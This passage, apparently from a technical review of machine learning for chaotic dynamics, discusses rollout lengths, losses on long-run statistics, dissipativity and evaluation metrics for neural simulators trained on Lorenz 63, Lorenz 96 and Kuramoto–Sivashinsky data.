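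The amount of forcing can determine what kind of system the network learns. In *Double Projection for Reconstructing Dynamical Systems*, Sip, Breyton and colleagues (2025) trained networks that can also use random noise to model changes in the data. One data set came from a system that jumps randomly between two stable states. When the networks received a true state at least every 40 steps, they imitated the jumps through deterministic chaos. With longer intervals, they learned two stable states and used noise to switch between them, as the real system does. For Lorenz data, short intervals and chaotic networks worked best. The formula for τ is based on deterministic chaos, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations. Sip and colleagues recommend trying a range of intervals.

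### Rollout lengths set by growth rates

Growth rates vary along a chaotic trajectory, so training rollouts could be longer where differences grow slowly. Nayanananda and Xie cap the product of each rollout's estimated growth rate μ and its duration at the same instability budget β. Each rollout lasts β/μ, up to a fixed maximum. This schedule covers the most trajectory data of any schedule within both limits.

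They tested it in 305 training runs on Lorenz 63, Lorenz 96 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The table gives the Lorenz 63 results, with time measured in Lyapunov times (1/λ, here about 1.15 time units). The valid time is the time until a forecast's error exceeds 0.3 standard deviations.

| Training rollouts on Lorenz 63 | Valid time |
|---|---|
| Fixed length between 0.1 and 0.5 | 4.1 to 4.7 |
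| Fixed length 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed length 2 | 0.4 |
| Adapted length, at most 0.5 | 4.1 to 4.7 |
| Adapted length, at most 2 | 4.1, 2.7 and 2.0 for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 |
| Total length 1, in three or five linked pieces | 5.1 |

With a maximum of 0.5, the adapted rollouts covered two to four times as much data per update as constant rollouts with the same budget. Each update took roughly four times as long, and accuracy didn't consistently improve. The differences in valid time ranged from −0.10 to +0.54, and every confidence interval included zero.

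With a maximum of 2, adaptation was harmful at the two larger budgets, probably because Nayanananda and Xie measured growth over half a Lyapunov time. This rate had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rate over two Lyapunov times, so the rule gave the longest rollouts to states whose slow growth often didn't last. The shorter maximum also changed other parts of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

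Training on linked pieces worked best. Each piece starts from recorded data, as in sparse teacher forcing, and the loss includes a penalty if one piece doesn't end where the next begins. These runs took about six times as much computation per update as the short fixed rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show that linked pieces would still do best with equal total computation.

### Training on long-run statistics

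Even after its forecast has diverged from the true trajectory, a simulator can produce states with the right long-run frequency. A chaotic system has an invariant measure, the distribution of states over a very long run, which is the same for almost every starting state that leads to the same attractor. In *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) train on this distribution as well as on short forecasts.

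One version of the loss computes chosen statistics, such as each variable and its rate of change, along the true and simulated runs. It then penalises a fast approximation of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. The other version instead compares features from a second network, which is first trained to give similar features for two stretches of the same trajectory and different features for stretches of different trajectories. Both versions keep the ordinary loss over a short horizon, because a simulator that produced the right states in random order would still match their distribution perfectly.

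The table shows median errors on Lorenz 96 when the measurement noise was 30% of the system's natural variation.

| Training loss | Error in distribution of statistics | Error in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short forecasts only | 0.215 | 0.440 |
| With Wasserstein distance | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| With learned features | 0.132 | 0.064 |

At 10% noise, the added losses still improved the distribution but made the growth rate less accurate, with errors of 0.050 and 0.065 instead of 0.013. The method also assumes that the recorded system has already settled onto its attractor and that no outside input changes over time, so it doesn't suit a reservoir with changing well rates.

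Special losses may be unnecessary if the one-step map is accurate enough. In *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems*, Wang, Bonev and colleagues (2026) prove that a small enough one-step error gives long-run statistics of any desired accuracy, provided the attractor is hyperbolic. At every state of a hyperbolic attractor, the directions in which differences grow are clearly separated from those in which they shrink. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for the one-step error, but Wang and colleagues report that errors of 10 to 20% were sufficient in practice. Hyperbolicity is hard to establish for a realistic system, and even the Lorenz 63 attractor is not strictly hyperbolic because it includes an equilibrium.

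### Bounded but still chaotic

Dissipativity is a weaker requirement than contraction that still prevents a rollout from diverging to infinity. One sufficient condition is that

‖G(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖ + b, with c < 1,

for every state x. Repeated use gives ‖x̂ₙ‖ ≤ cⁿ‖x̂₀‖ + b/(1 − c), so every rollout ends up in a bounded region. The condition limits the size of a state and puts no limit on how fast two states inside that region may separate.

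A one-dimensional map can have both properties. Let G(x) = 1 − 2|x| for x between −1 and 1, and G(x) = −(1 + |x|)/2 elsewhere. Outside the interval, each step halves the state's distance to it, so a state at 101 is within 0.1 of the interval after ten steps. Inside the interval, G doubles small differences, so a difference of 0.001 can grow to about 1 in ten steps. Here c = 0.5, b = 1 and L = 2.

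Zongyi Li and colleagues (2022) added a dissipative penalty to the training of learned simulators. Jiang and colleagues warn that when one network has to cover several attractors, such a penalty can make it insensitive to the system's parameters. Dissipativity also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a map that sends every state to zero is dissipative.

It would have prevented the failures that Nayanananda and Xie saw on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Most of their networks made useful forecasts for about two Lyapunov times, but none of the 195 long rollouts lasted 200 Lyapunov times. Half had failed by about 16, either by returning meaningless numbers or exceeding five times the largest value in the reference run.

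### Measures of success

Trajectory error remains useful for as long as the system is predictable. Measuring valid time in Lyapunov times (1/λ) makes results comparable across systems and shows how close a network comes to a perfect model. A perfect model with a starting error of e₀ standard deviations would, on average, keep its error below 0.3 standard deviations for ln(0.3/e₀) Lyapunov times. The best networks in the Lorenz 63 table had a valid time of 5.1 Lyapunov times, so they did about as well as a perfect model whose starting state was off by 0.2% of a standard deviation.

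For longer runs, Mikhaeil and colleagues compare how often the true and simulated systems visit each part of the state space. They also compare power spectra, which show how a system's variation divides among fast and slow oscillations. This comparison detects states that occur in the wrong order. For weather, comparing the strength of patterns at each wavelength reveals blurring. For an ensemble, the spread of the forecasts should also match the typical error of their average.

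In a chaotic system, a trained network should match the true growth rate of small differences, not make it as low as possible. On Lorenz 63, networks trained on short rollouts had growth rates within about 0.02 of the true 0.907. With fixed rollouts of one or two Lyapunov times, the average error in growth rate was between 1.24 and 1.62, so the typical network either was not chaotic or amplified differences more than twice as fast as the real system. All of these networks stayed bounded for 200 Lyapunov times, so they would all have passed a test for stability alone.
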